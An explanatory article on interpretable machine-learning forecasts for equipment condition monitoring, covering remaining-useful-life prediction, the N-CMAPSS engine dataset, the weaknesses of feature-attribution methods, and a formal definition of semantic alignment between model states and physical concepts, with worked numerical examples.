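# Interpretable forecasting models in industrial monitoring, and what goes wrong when their concepts stop matching the equipment

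## How forecasting models are used to monitor equipment

Condition monitoring means measuring a machine while it runs to judge its state without taking it apart. Sensors record temperature, vibration, pressure or flow, and engineers use the readings to estimate how worn the machine is and when it will fail. Machine-learning models now do much of this estimating. Most of them compute forecasts through internal numbers that engineers cannot interpret. A few recent models use named physical quantities, such as the wear of one turbine, which an engineer can compare with the machine and correct. These corrections are useful only while the named number in the model still corresponds to the physical quantity in the machine, which can stop being the case.

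### From readings to decisions

Maintenance engineers distinguish between anomalies, faults and failures. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2023) defines an anomaly as a significant departure from normal operation, a fault as a departure beyond the permitted range, and a failure as a fault that permanently disrupts the system's function. A pump that runs warm on a hot day shows an anomaly. If its bearing has cracked, it has a fault, and when the shaft seizes, it has failed. Diagnostics covers whether a fault exists now, which component it is in, and how severe it is, while prognostics covers future damage. The prognostics part of *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines*, a family of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a prognosis as an estimate of the time to failure and the probability of one or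 more failure modes. A prognosis can never be exact because it depends on future deterioration.

The central quantity in prognostics is remaining useful life (RUL), the time or number of operating cycles left before equipment can no longer do its job. For an aircraft engine, a cycle is one flight. An engine that reaches its end of life on flight 75 had an RUL of 25 after flight 50, but nobody could have measured that at the time. Pashami and colleagues point out that validating an RUL forecast therefore requires waiting for the equipment to wear out, which can take years.

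A health index is a single number that describes the current condition of equipment. It typically starts near 1 for new equipment and falls to 0 at the point where the operator must take the equipment out of service. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026) divides forecasting methods into direct and indirect. Direct methods map sensor histories straight to remaining useful life (RUL). Indirect methods first build a health index, or some other measure of degradation, and then extrapolate it to a failure threshold. Engineers can inspect this intermediate measure, but a badly specified index biases the RUL estimate even when the extrapolation is sound.

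Operators use these forecasts to decide whether to inspect the machine, run it at lower load, order a part, repair or replace the part, or carry on. Older strategies need no forecast for the individual machine. Reactive maintenance repairs machines after they fail, and preventive maintenance replaces parts at intervals based on population statistics, which wastes the remaining life of healthy parts. Predictive maintenance tries to act on the condition of the particular machine. Researchers often simplify the decision to fit a benchmark. For instance, *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (2023) treats each engine as a single component for which a planner chooses when to order and when to replace. Real cases are more complicated. In an example from Pashami and colleagues, repairing a wind turbine requires spare parts, transport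 to the site, staff, and weather that allows work on a tall tower. If the diagnosis is wrong, the crew replaces a healthy component and leaves the failing one in service.

### The three steps inside a forecasting model

De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, fit a broad class of deep-learning models for time series into one template. Write xₜ for the sensor reading at time t. The model computes, in order:

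uₜ = ENC(x₀, …, xₜ)

zₜ₊₁ = PROP(past values of z, uₜ)

ŷ = DEC(zₜ₊₁)

Encoding condenses the readings so far into a list of numbers, uₜ. Propagation combines that list with the latent state z, the numbers the model carries forward from earlier steps, and computes the state for the next step. Decoding turns the new state into the forecast ŷ, which may be a failure probability, an RUL or the next stretch of temperatures. De Felice and colleagues sketch a version for equipment monitoring in which a convolutional network condenses the temperature history, a small neural network advances the state by one step, and a linear layer turns the result into a failure score.

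Training adjusts all three steps until the forecasts fit the recorded outcomes, but it does not constrain what any single entry of z represents. Only ŷ has a meaning from the start, because people supplied its labels. Yan and colleagues treat the state from which their method forecasts as an approximate summary of the sensor history, not as the machine's true physical state. De Felice and colleagues use the term "semantic alignment" for agreement between a model's internal quantities and an expert's concepts. Ordinary training may produce this agreement by chance but does not guarantee it.

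Models follow this template loosely and differ most in the middle step, propagation. A recurrent network carries a state from one moment to the next. In a transformer, De Felice and colleagues use "propagation" for the stack of attention layers, which exchange information among the readings in a window. Some remaining-useful-life (RUL) models carry nothing over between windows. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Forest, Rombach and Fink, 2024) studies models that first predict named concepts and then compute the forecast from them. These models make a forecast for each 500-second window and average the forecasts over each flight. Earlier events in the engine can affect a window's forecast only through the traces they left in that window's readings.

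### Overheating, thermal stress and degradation

De Felice and colleagues give the example of an engineer who monitors an industrial system through its temperature readings. A deep model forecasts imminent failure, but its latent state doesn't help her decide what to do, because she thinks in terms of overheating, thermal stress and degradation. Overheating is a yes-or-no condition, met when the temperature is above a critical limit. Thermal stress, as they use the term, is cumulative exposure to high temperature, and degradation is the wear this exposure causes in a component.

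Suppose the limit is 90 °C and the hourly sensor readings are 85, 95, 100 and 88 °C. The engineer notes overheating in the second and third hours. De Felice and colleagues leave the formula for cumulative exposure open, but a simple one adds up the degrees above the limit each hour, giving running totals of 0, 5, 15 and 15 degree-hours. By the fourth hour the overheating has stopped, but the total is still 15, which cannot be calculated from the latest reading alone. A model that uses this total to forecast must either take the whole history as input or carry the total forward in its state. To estimate degradation, the engineer also needs a rule for how much wear a degree-hour causes in this component, and an inspection to confirm it.

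A mechanical engineer would object to the name "thermal stress" here. In mechanics it means the stress that arises when something prevents a heated body from expanding. For a bar with both ends rigidly fixed and an even temperature throughout, its size is

σ = E · α · ΔT

where E is the stiffness of the material (Young's modulus), α the fraction by which it expands per degree, and ΔT the change in temperature. Take steel with E = 200 GPa and α = 12 millionths per degree, and heat it by 50 degrees. A free bar would grow by 0.06 per cent. The fixed bar cannot, and carries a compressive stress of 120 MPa.

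Thermal stress and the running total of degree-hours can each occur without the other. Heating the fixed bar from 20 to 70 °C produces those 120 MPa of stress but adds no degree-hours, because the bar stays below the 90 °C limit. A free bar held at a uniform 100 °C for ten hours accumulates 100 degree-hours but has no thermal stress. The stress in the fixed bar also disappears when it cools to its starting temperature, provided the steel has stayed elastic, whereas the running total never decreases. An engineer who mistook the total for stress might check how the part is held instead of how long it has been hot, so "accumulated heat exposure" is the safer name for the total.

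### Where degradation data come from

To learn to predict remaining useful life (RUL), a model ordinarily needs run-to-failure records, which are sensor histories that continue until the equipment fails, so that the remaining life at every earlier reading is known. Such records are scarce, even though sensor readings are plentiful. *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) explains that safety-critical machines seldom fail, and that operators service them so heavily that few run to failure. It adds that manufacturers and operators are reluctant to publish data on the failures that do occur because of the possible legal consequences.

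Researchers can make up for the shortage of failure data by running a component on a test rig under heavy load, or planting a fault in it, and recording what follows. Pashami and colleagues observe that many industrial methods for predicting remaining useful life (RUL) were first developed this way, and that these methods assume later data will come from the same population as the rig data. A machine that does varied work in changing conditions may deteriorate in ways that never occurred on the rig.

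Data from fleets in service reflect real operating conditions, but most records end before the machine fails. Forest and colleagues note that after a breakdown, the workshop can document which component failed and how. Survival analysis, which estimates the distribution of failure times across a population, can also use the incomplete records. Another option is to predict something easier than the exact RUL. For example, Pashami and colleagues describe a study of city buses that aimed to forecast air-system failures within a three-month horizon.

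Simulators can generate any number of failures and provide the machine's exact internal condition, but the simulated wear follows equations that a modeler chose.

### The N-CMAPSS engines

Forest and colleagues tested their models on N-CMAPSS, a dataset of simulated turbofan engines that Arias Chao and colleagues generated with NASA's C-MAPSS engine simulator. An older dataset from the same simulator, published in 2008, gives one snapshot of sensor readings per flight. N-CMAPSS covers the climb, cruise and descent of each flight, using flight conditions recorded on board a real commercial jet. It includes 128 engines and seven failure modes.

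Air enters a turbofan through the fan. Part of it bypasses the core, and the rest passes through a low-pressure compressor, a high-pressure compressor, the combustion chamber, a high-pressure turbine and a low-pressure turbine. According to PHM Society's *2021 Data Challenge* (2021), one shaft connects the high-pressure compressor and turbine, and another connects the fan with the low-pressure compressor and turbine. In the simulator, each of the five rotating components has two degradation parameters, one for efficiency and one for flow capacity. The simulator takes these ten parameters and four flight conditions (altitude, Mach number, throttle setting and air temperature at the fan inlet) as inputs and produces 14 sensor readings.

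Nobody can observe the ten parameters on a real engine. The dataset includes them with the readings, so a researcher can compare a model's estimate of turbine wear with the value that produced the readings. Forest and colleagues turned the parameters into yes-or-no concepts by marking a component as degraded once the worse of its two parameters fell to −0.0015 or below. This label does not start at the same time as the fault in the simulator.

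Every engine starts with a small, random amount of wear, which increases linearly with each flight until a faster, abnormal decline begins. The simulator adds up the power that a component has consumed or produced over its past flights, and starts the fault once the total energy exceeds a randomly drawn limit. The damage then grows roughly as exp(a·tᵇ) − 1, where t is the number of flights since onset, a is between 0.001 and 0.003, and b is between 1.4 and 1.6. At the midpoints of these ranges, the damage after 40 flights is about ten times the damage after 10. The accumulated energy is the closest quantity in N-CMAPSS to the engineer's accumulated heat exposure, but the files don't include it, so a researcher can directly check a model's estimate of wear but not its estimate of the exposure that caused it.

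Arias Chao and colleagues calculate an engine's health index from four safety margins. Three are surge margins, which measure how far the fan and the two compressors are from a breakdown of the airflow, and the fourth concerns the exhaust gas temperature. For each margin they compute 1 − w/w_max, where w is the departure from a new engine and w_max is the largest departure allowed. The index is the smallest of the four results, so an engine with 80, 70, 60 and 10 per cent of its margins left has an index of 0.1. An engine's life ends when its index reaches zero or after about 100 flights.

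*Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset Under Real Flight Conditions* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) lists the individual histories of nine engines in a subset called DS02. The three test engines all have the same combined fault in both turbines but differ in the length of their flights. The hours below are calculated from the number of readings, at one per second, and cover flight above 10,000 feet.

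| Test engine | Flight length | Recorded hours | Fault onset (flight) | End of life (flight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | long | 183 | 19 | 59 |
| 15 | medium | 119 | 24 | 67 |
| 14 | short | 44 | 36 | 76 |

The three engines lasted 40, 43 and 40 flights after the fault began, so most of the difference in their lifetimes comes from when it began. The comparison also depends on whether remaining useful life is measured in flights or hours, because engine 14 made the most flights of the three but logged by far the fewest hours. Engines 14 and 15 also make shorter, lower flights than the six training engines, so DS02 is a mild test of whether a model works under unfamiliar operating conditions.

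These lifetimes should not be applied to a real fleet. Arias Chao and colleagues accelerated the ageing, since real engines last for thousands of flights, and included only faults they could model as changes in flow and efficiency. They also had no real data to characterise the sensor noise, so they added random noise at a level consistent with published measurement uncertainties.

Published scores on N-CMAPSS need similar care. Cheng and Miao (2026), in *CruiseBench*, compared the set-ups of 15 earlier studies and found little agreement. Some studies keep every reading, while others keep one in a thousand. At least one uses the simulator's degradation parameters as inputs, which an airline would not have. Many researchers also cap the RUL that the model has to predict, because early wear is too faint to detect. Under the cap that Cheng and Miao set for DS02, an engine with 35 flights left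 and an engine with 50 left are both labelled 34, so a perfect score doesn't show whether the model can tell them apart.

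## Why engineers need forecasts expressed in physical concepts

The case for physical concepts starts from what a maintenance team has to decide. Pashami and colleagues list four things the team needs to know once a model has detected a problem: which component is at fault, how severe the fault is and what else it could damage, which repair plan suits the operator's priorities, and why the fault arose. The argument then runs as follows:

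1. To choose an action, an engineer needs at least the component and the cause.
2. A predicted failure date gives neither.
3. Before the failure happens, she can check a model's account of component and cause only if it concerns things she can measure or inspect.
4. So a forecast meant to guide maintenance should be computed from such things and should show them to her.

Suppose the model in the temperature example forecasts failure in 20 days. If the cause is overheating, the engineer can lower the load or repair the cooling, and the machine may run longer than that. If the cause is a lack of lubricant in a bearing, she needs a different crew and perhaps a new bearing. She can't tell from the date alone which repair is needed. Physical concepts also let her check the model's output against measurements. She can compare 15 degree-hours above 90 °C with the temperature log, but she has nothing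 to compare with a value of 0.8 in entry 17 of the model's latent state.

Not every forecast needs to be expressed in physical concepts. Pashami and colleagues concede that some repairs only involve swapping one self-contained unit, and then the planner mostly needs a date. A plant could also use a separate diagnostic model to identify the component and an uninterpretable model to forecast the date. But the forecasting model may have reacted to something other than the fault that the diagnostic model found, so the diagnosis gives the engineer no reason to believe the date. Pashami and colleagues also claim that the value of predictive maintenance depends much less on the accuracy of the alarms than on what operators do about them. They support this with industrial cases, not with a measurement.

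### Structural and semantic opacity

De Felice and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Facchini and Termine and by Boge, separate two reasons why a person may fail to understand a model. Structural opacity means not knowing how the computation runs. Semantic opacity means not knowing what the variables in it stand for. A linear model can be free of the first and still have the second. Take a state of two numbers, updated at each step by

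z₁′ = 0.9·z₁ + 0.2·z₂

z₂′ = 0.95·z₂

with a failure score of 0.3·z₁′ + 0.1·z₂′. From the state (2, 1) the model moves to (2.0, 0.95), and the score is 0.695. Anyone can redo this on a pocket calculator. But if z₁ and z₂ are numbers that a neural network extracted from the sensor history, the engineer has no idea what the 2.0 refers to, and so no grounds for accepting or rejecting it.

Now suppose someone establishes that z₁ is the accumulated heat exposure. The engineer can immediately see an error, because the model shrinks z₁ by 10 per cent per step whenever z₂ is zero, and a running total of degree-hours never shrinks. She could already see the arithmetic, but she couldn't tell it was wrong until she knew what z₁ meant.

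De Felice and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which a model has separate variables for temperature, heat exposure and degradation but connects them through a dense neural network. The engineer can read each value but can't see how one influenced another. Their definition of semantic alignment therefore covers the relations between variables as well as the variables themselves.

### What feature attribution offers

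Most work on explaining industrial models uses feature attribution instead of physical concepts. Feature attribution gives each input a number for its influence on one prediction. The method is post-hoc, meaning analysts apply it to a finished model without changing how the model forecasts. For sensor data, the inputs form a grid of sensors by time steps, and the result is usually a heatmap over that grid.

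Saliency is the simplest version. It takes the derivative of the forecast with respect to each reading, in other words how much the forecast would move if that reading changed slightly. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) cuts the window into segments, overwrites random selections of them with filler values, and records the forecasts. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to altered windows that resemble the original, and the coefficients are the attributions. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. With n segments, the share of segment i is

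φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of other segments, and v(S) is the forecast when only the segments in S keep their real readings. The formula averages the change that segment i makes over all the orders in which one could restore the segments. The number of sets doubles with each added segment, so in practice programs evaluate only a sample.

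Applied to the four hourly readings from the temperature example, and to an invented model whose risk score is simply the accumulated heat exposure (15 degree-hours), the calculation looks like this:

| Hour | Reading | Saliency | Attribution with 85 °C as filler | Attribution with 95 °C as filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 °C | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | 95 °C | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 °C | 1 | 10 | 5 |
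| 4 | 88 °C | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The filler columns give the drop in the score when the filler replaces that hour's reading. SHAP gives the same values here because each hour adds to the total independently. With 85 °C as filler, the engineer learns that the second and third hours raised the score and that the third mattered more. This is correct, and it would reassure her if she had suspected the model of reacting to something irrelevant. But the heatmap doesn't show that 90 °C is the limit, that the excess adds up over time, or which component it wears. It also can't attribute any of the score to heat from before the window began. A heatmap that singles out one sensor can at least narrow the search for the component, so Pashami and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that feature importance, by far the most popular kind of explanation, meets none of the maintenance team's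 needs.

Attribution methods can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose the invented model raises an alarm once exposure reaches 5 degree-hours, and replaced readings are set to 85 °C. Replacing either hot hour alone leaves the alarm on, so one-at-a-time replacement gives both hours an attribution of zero. SHAP gives each hour one half.

### How well attributions hold up on sensor data

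In their review of earlier work on RUL forecasting, Forest and colleagues note that LIME's linear models were poor approximations of the network they were supposed to explain. They also note that attribution methods may rank the same features differently, and that attributions on sensor series often look noisy and scattered, even to a domain expert. For example, in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) computed attributions for a quarter-second vibration recording of 16,000 samples. They could hardly see any pattern in the result, although the network had correctly detected a bearing fault.

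Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, measured several of these problems. They applied five explanation methods to a convolutional network that forecasts remaining useful life (RUL) for N-CMAPSS engines, using 256 windows of 20 variables by 160 time steps. In one test, a method succeeded if it gave the same explanation both times it was run on the same window. When masked segments were filled with their own mean or random noise, LIME's scores correspond to between one and three successes in 256, and SHAP never succeeded. When the segments were filled with a constant zero or one, both methods always succeeded. These scores overstate the practical problem because the test counts even a tiny difference as a failure.

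Solís-Martín and colleagues also tested whether similar windows receive similar explanations, using a rank correlation that would ideally be 1. Saliency scored 0.06, and SHAP scored between 0.03 and 0.23 depending on the filler. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's inner layers to highlight whole regions of the window, scored highest at 0.65, after the researchers searched over its settings.

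*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested explanation methods on the older C-MAPSS engines by blanking out the 20 per cent of cells that each method ranked highest and measuring how far the predicted RUL moved. It moved by about 36 cycles for integrated gradients, which adds up derivatives on the way from a blank window to the real one, and by 35 for occlusion, which blanks one small patch at a time. For the attention weights of a transformer, it moved by only 13. The comparison is not entirely fair to attention, because the other two methods explained a recurrent network instead of the transformer, and occlusion uses the same blanking as the test.

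The result on retraining matters more to an engineer. Adding 5 per cent noise to the readings left the attribution rankings almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.98. Retraining the same recurrent network from a different random start lowered the correlation to 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. The networks were small and the comparison covered only 40 engines, so the exact values are only a rough guide. Both sets of attributions may be correct, because the two networks may rely on different readings. In that case, a heatmap describes one trained network, and the engineer can't treat it as evidence about the engine.

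The choice of filler, which changed the signs in the table above, also causes trouble on real data. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *GRAIL* that the filler often dominates the explanation, because a stretch of sensor data has no natural "off" state. Their method fills gaps with artificial but plausible signal. On FordA, a set of industrial sensor recordings, its explanations scored 0.86 for faithfulness when the test replaced evidence with that same kind of signal, and 0.05 when the test used a neutral filler. An engineer who reads that an explanation is "faithful" therefore needs to know how the test removed the evidence.

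### Objections to building concepts in

The best case for post-hoc explanation comes from the same bearing study. When a bearing's outer ring is cracked, each ball knocks as it rolls over the crack, and engineers can calculate the frequency of the knocks from the rotation speed and the bearing's geometry. They look for a peak at that frequency in the envelope spectrum, which shows the frequencies at which the vibration's strength rises and falls. Decker and colleagues added a mathematical transformation before the trained convolutional network so that the attributions applied to these frequencies instead of individual samples. This replaced an unreadable heatmap with one that engineers can judge, and it showed that the network had relied mainly on the knock frequency.

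They then trained three networks on artificially damaged bearings, and each found over 99 per cent of the faults. On genuine damage, the convolutional network still found 96 per cent, the recurrent network 81 per cent and the fully connected network 64 per cent. The networks ranked in the same order by the share of attribution that fell on the knock frequency and its multiples, for faults that engineers could also detect. With only three networks, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six, but an engineer would want this kind of warning before installation.

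De Felice and colleagues reply that an explanation is a different model from the one that makes the prediction, so it isn't guaranteed to reflect what the predicting model uses. This is a fair criticism of LIME, which fits a second model. It applies less to the method of Decker and colleagues, which leaves the network unchanged and only re-expresses its input. However, their method needs a known formula for converting the readings into the engineer's terms and back. Such a formula exists for knock frequencies, but usually not for turbine wear.

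*GRAIL* also tries to explain models in the expert's own units, such as the named waves of a heartbeat, but its industrial datasets had no named regions. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (2023) goes further and uses simulated resonances to find directions inside a trained network that correspond to vibration concepts. Forest and colleagues object that, with such methods, the network may not have captured a concept it was never trained on, and an engineer can't correct the concept's value and have the network recompute the forecast.

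Other critics would say that accuracy is enough. An operator who has seen a model be right a hundred times has a good reason to follow it, whatever its variables mean. Insisting on the engineer's concepts could even do harm. In the bearing study, the networks also used other characteristics of the signal to detect faults that show no peak at the knock frequency. A model limited to that peak, the textbook symptom, would miss those faults.

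A model's track record covers only the conditions in which it was collected. When Decker and colleagues changed the rotation speed from 1,500 to 900 revolutions per minute, the convolutional network found 58 per cent of the faults, despite its near-perfect training score. Pashami and colleagues describe a model that learns from a year in which certain faults occurred only in winter. It may come to rely on the outdoor temperature and miss the same faults in summer. An engineer could foresee this if she knew what the model was using. Forest and colleagues report that using physical concepts caused little or no loss of accuracy on simulated engines, which weakens the case against requiring them.

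The remaining objection is that engineers who know the physics don't need to learn concepts from data. Forest and colleagues accept that models built from physical equations or expert rules are interpretable from the start. Such models can also perform about as well as neural networks. As a baseline, Decker and colleagues used a simple rule that reports a fault when enough of the envelope spectrum's energy lies at the knock frequency and its multiples. At the unfamiliar speed, the rule found 84 per cent of the faults, but only 66 per cent of its alarms were correct, compared with 99 per cent of the convolutional network's. On a score that balances the two rates, the rule got 0.74 and the network 0.73. However, the rule had an advantage because the researchers tuned its threshold on each test set. On real damage at the original speed, the network was clearly better.

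Forest and colleagues answer that people who turn to machine learning typically don't know how their equipment degrades. That is probably true of degradation as a whole, but not of every step towards it. In the temperature example, a program can compute overheating and accumulated exposure directly from the readings, and only the rule for wear is missing. The objection therefore holds for concepts that can be calculated, and a sensible design would use machine learning only for the others.

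### Whether explanations help workers decide

The case for interpretable forecasts assumes that people make better decisions when they can see the reasons for a model's output. The best industrial evidence comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which reports a randomised experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Forty-eight experienced workers each judged 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. Every worker saw a reference image of a faultless board and a quality score from a model. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap showing where the model had detected a possible defect.

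| Result | Score only | Score and heatmap | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Wrong model predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on faultless and defective boards. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the model alone, partly because they overruled it more often when it was right. The average worker with a heatmap roughly matched the model, and 73 per cent of the workers with heatmaps beat it. They were also no slower, at about five seconds per image. An accurate score was therefore not enough, even with a human making the final decision, though the last column could also be used to argue for full automation.

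Senoner and colleagues repeated the manufacturing task with untrained people recruited online, who gained 6.3 percentage points from the heatmap, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. If the heatmap helped mainly by letting experts check the model's reasoning against their own knowledge, the gap would probably be wider. The heatmap seems more likely to have helped by showing people where to look.

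The main reason for caution about time series is that heatmaps are harder to check there than on images. A worker who sees a highlighted corner of a circuit board can look there for a missing part. An engineer who sees a highlighted stretch of a temperature curve can confirm that the temperature was high, but not that the machine will fail in 20 days, because the failure hasn't happened yet and the wear that leads to it is usually out of sight. A named concept would give her something to inspect, but Senoner and colleagues tested heatmaps, not concepts. Even on images the benefit varied. In a parallel experiment with 113 radiologists, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent, but radiologists who had them overruled slightly fewer of the model's wrong predictions than those without (51 against 58 per cent).

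There seems to be no comparable trial in which maintenance engineers act on forecasts from sensor data. The nearest studies test other people on other tasks. In *INSIGHTS* (2026), 103 participants studied example-based summaries of a time-series model and then had to identify how it behaved. They were right 68 or 77 per cent of the time, depending on the type of summary, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. They understood something about the model but did not have to use it to make a decision.

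In *XForecast* (2024), participants drew their own forecasts for 20 time series, first without and then with a written explanation. Explanations that the researchers' metrics had rated useful improved accuracy by 5 per cent, and those rated not useful reduced it by 11 per cent. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment on image classifiers, in which participants who saw uninformative heatmaps predicted the classifier's decisions less well than those who saw none.

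## What it means for a latent state to match a physical quantity

An engineer who sees "accumulated heat exposure: 15 degree-hours" on a screen will assume that the number is the running total she could calculate from the temperature log. A forecasting model also computes the next value of that number, which has to be an exposure too. De Felice and colleagues formally define what this requires. Their position paper argues for the definition and sketches a model that would satisfy it, but reports no experiment.

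### Instantaneous and dynamic concepts

De Felice and colleagues treat a concept as a random variable that has a meaning people understand and a value at every time step. An instantaneous concept, such as overheating in their example, describes the system up to the present. The model doesn't need to predict its next value, because that value is undefined, unpredictable or irrelevant to the task. A dynamic concept, such as accumulated heat exposure (which they call "thermal stress"), has future values that the user wants to forecast and that a model can infer from the readings.

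Whether a concept is dynamic or instantaneous depends partly on what the engineer wants to know. If she asks whether the machine will be above 90 °C in an hour, overheating is a dynamic concept. If she only wants the total exposure so far, exposure is instantaneous, even though calculating it takes the whole temperature history.

### The two alignment conditions

Write Iₜ for the true value of an instantaneous concept at time t, and Dₜ for that of a dynamic concept. As before, uₜ is what the model encodes from the readings and zₜ₊₁ is the state it propagates to the next step. The two are semantically aligned with the concepts if, at every time t,

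P(uₜ = Iₜ | x₀, …, xₜ) = 1

P(zₜ₊₁ = Dₜ₊₁ | x₀, …, xₜ) = 1

Given the readings so far, the encoded value must equal the concept's present value, and the propagated value must equal its next value. Ideally, both equalities would hold for every history that could occur, but nobody can check that, so De Felice and colleagues require them only for the readings that did occur. A model that labels photographs has to meet only the first condition, the one on uₜ, because it has no next step to predict.

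In the earlier example, with hourly readings of 85, 95, 100 and 88 °C, the overheating entry must be 1 after the third reading because 100 °C is above the limit of 90 °C. The propagated exposure must be 15, the total at hour four, and the model must produce it before the fourth reading arrives.

The first three readings don't determine the total at hour four. The fourth reading was 88 °C, so the total stayed at 15, but a reading of 98 °C would have raised it to 23. De Felice and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both concepts are functions of the readings up to time t. A running total that includes the next hour's heat doesn't meet that assumption. The assumption holds if the engineer counts with an hour's delay, so that the value for hour four covers heat up to hour three. It also holds if the dynamic concept is her own forecast of the exposure, but then the model can match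 her forecast perfectly even when that forecast is wrong about the machine.

### Relations that the expert accepts

Semantic alignment also covers the relations between concepts, which De Felice and colleagues call mechanisms and for which they set a separate condition. A mechanism is a conditional probability distribution: for each value of an input concept V_in, it gives the probability of each value of an output concept V_out. An exact formula is the special case in which one value has probability one. The expert specifies a set M of relations that she considers admissible, and the mechanism is aligned if

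P(V_out | V_in) ∈ M

If V_in is the exposure now and V_out is the degradation an hour later, M might contain every relation in which more exposure never means less degradation. An expert can narrow M to a single physical law or specify only a general property, such as monotonicity, stability or sparsity.

Alignment in this sense depends on the expert, and it can be weak. A rule in which one degree-hour destroys the whole bearing satisfies monotonicity, and an expert who states no constraints accepts every mechanism. Membership in M shows that the model is consistent with the constraints the expert stated, but not that the relation is right for this machine. De Felice and colleagues claim only that their definitions give a necessary condition for interpretability.

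### The monitoring model, step by step

An appendix to the paper applies the definitions to the temperature example. In the table below, a hat marks a value computed by the model. The formulas are from De Felice and colleagues, but the numbers are invented. Here g adds 5 degree-hours, f multiplies by 0.01, and the score is −5 + ĥₜ + 0.1·ŝₜ₊₁ + 6·ŵₜ₊₁.

| Quantity | Formula | Value after the third hour |
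|---|---|---|
| Overheating now | ĥₜ = 1 if xₜ is above the threshold, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Exposure now | ŝₜ = TCN(x₀, …, xₜ) | 15 |
| Exposure next hour | ŝₜ₊₁ = g(ŝₜ) | 20 |
| Degradation next hour | ŵₜ₊₁ = f(ŝₜ) | 0.15 |
| Failure score | ŷₜ₊₁ = linear function of ĥₜ, ŝₜ₊₁ and ŵₜ₊₁ | −1.1 |

The threshold needs no training. The TCN (temporal convolutional network) slides learned filters along the temperature series and has to learn to output the exposure. The functions g and f make up the propagation step. The linear decoder produces a logit, the logarithm of the odds of failure. Here the logit is −1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 25 per cent. Because the decoder is linear, the engineer can see that overheating contributed 1 to the logit, exposure 2 and degradation 0.9. If she corrects the exposure from 20 to 15, the probability falls to 17 per cent.

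As written, the sketch cannot satisfy its own definition, because g does not receive the current temperature. Suppose two machines have each accumulated 15 degree-hours, and one stays at 100 °C while the other has cooled to 80 °C. An hour later their totals are 25 and 15, but g returns the same answer for both because its only input is 15. Passing the current temperature to g would fix this, and the general template already includes the encoded readings in its propagation step. Similarly, f assigns equal wear to any two machines with equal exposure, even if one was more worn when it entered service. The simulated N-CMAPSS engines, for example, start with different amounts of wear. To account for this, f would need the previous wear as an input.

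De Felice and colleagues suggest making g monotonically non-decreasing, for example by allowing only non-negative weights, because heat damage is irreversible. But this constraint only ensures that g never lowers its output when its input rises, so it doesn't prevent accumulated heat from shrinking. The function g(s) = 0.9·s satisfies it, yet turns 15 degree-hours into 13.5, the same shrinkage that revealed the problem with the linear model in the discussion of opacity. Irreversibility requires g(s) ≥ s, which a designer can guarantee by writing g(s) = s + h(s) with h(s) ≥ 0.

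Even then, the guarantee covers only the forecast. The TCN recalculates the present exposure every hour, and its output can fall. In the example, the model forecasts 20 for the fourth hour, but the encoder should output 15 when that hour comes. An engineer watching the display would see a supposedly irreversible quantity go down.

De Felice and colleagues concede that imposing mathematical or physical constraints on readable variables can severely limit what a model can express. Adding a penalty during training is a simple alternative, but it guarantees little. They prefer to build the propagation step from small layers whose known properties are preserved when the layers are combined, though they describe this idea as speculation.

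### What the propagation loss supervises

To train such a model, De Felice and colleagues suggest a loss with three parts:

L = α·L_task + β·L_concept + γ·L_prop

The weights α, β and γ set how much each loss counts. The task loss compares the failure forecast with what happened. The concept loss compares the encoder's outputs, ĥₜ and ŝₜ, with the true overheating and exposure at the same moment. The propagation loss compares ŝₜ₊₁ and ŵₜ₊₁ with the true exposure and degradation one step later.

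The task loss and the concept loss don't by themselves keep the forecast exposure close to its true value. Suppose training doubles the output of g, raising the forecast exposure from 20 to 40, and halves the decoder's weight on it to 0.05. Exposure still contributes 2 to the score, so the failure forecast and the task loss are unchanged. The concept loss is also unchanged because it depends only on the present exposure. Without the propagation loss, training doesn't favor 20 over 40, even though the true total is 15 and the engineer reads the number as degree-hours. De Felice and colleagues say, without a worked example, that concepts can drift over time if designers omit this loss, even when the encoder is accurate at every step. They add that alignment could decay exponentially, but they don't derive this.

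The loss in the sketch measures error only one step ahead. Forecasting a failure 20 days away in hourly steps would mean applying g 480 times in a row. If g overshoots by 0.1 degree-hours each time, the one-step loss barely increases, but the final total is 48 degree-hours too high. A designer who needs long forecasts would also have to compare the propagated values with labels many steps ahead.

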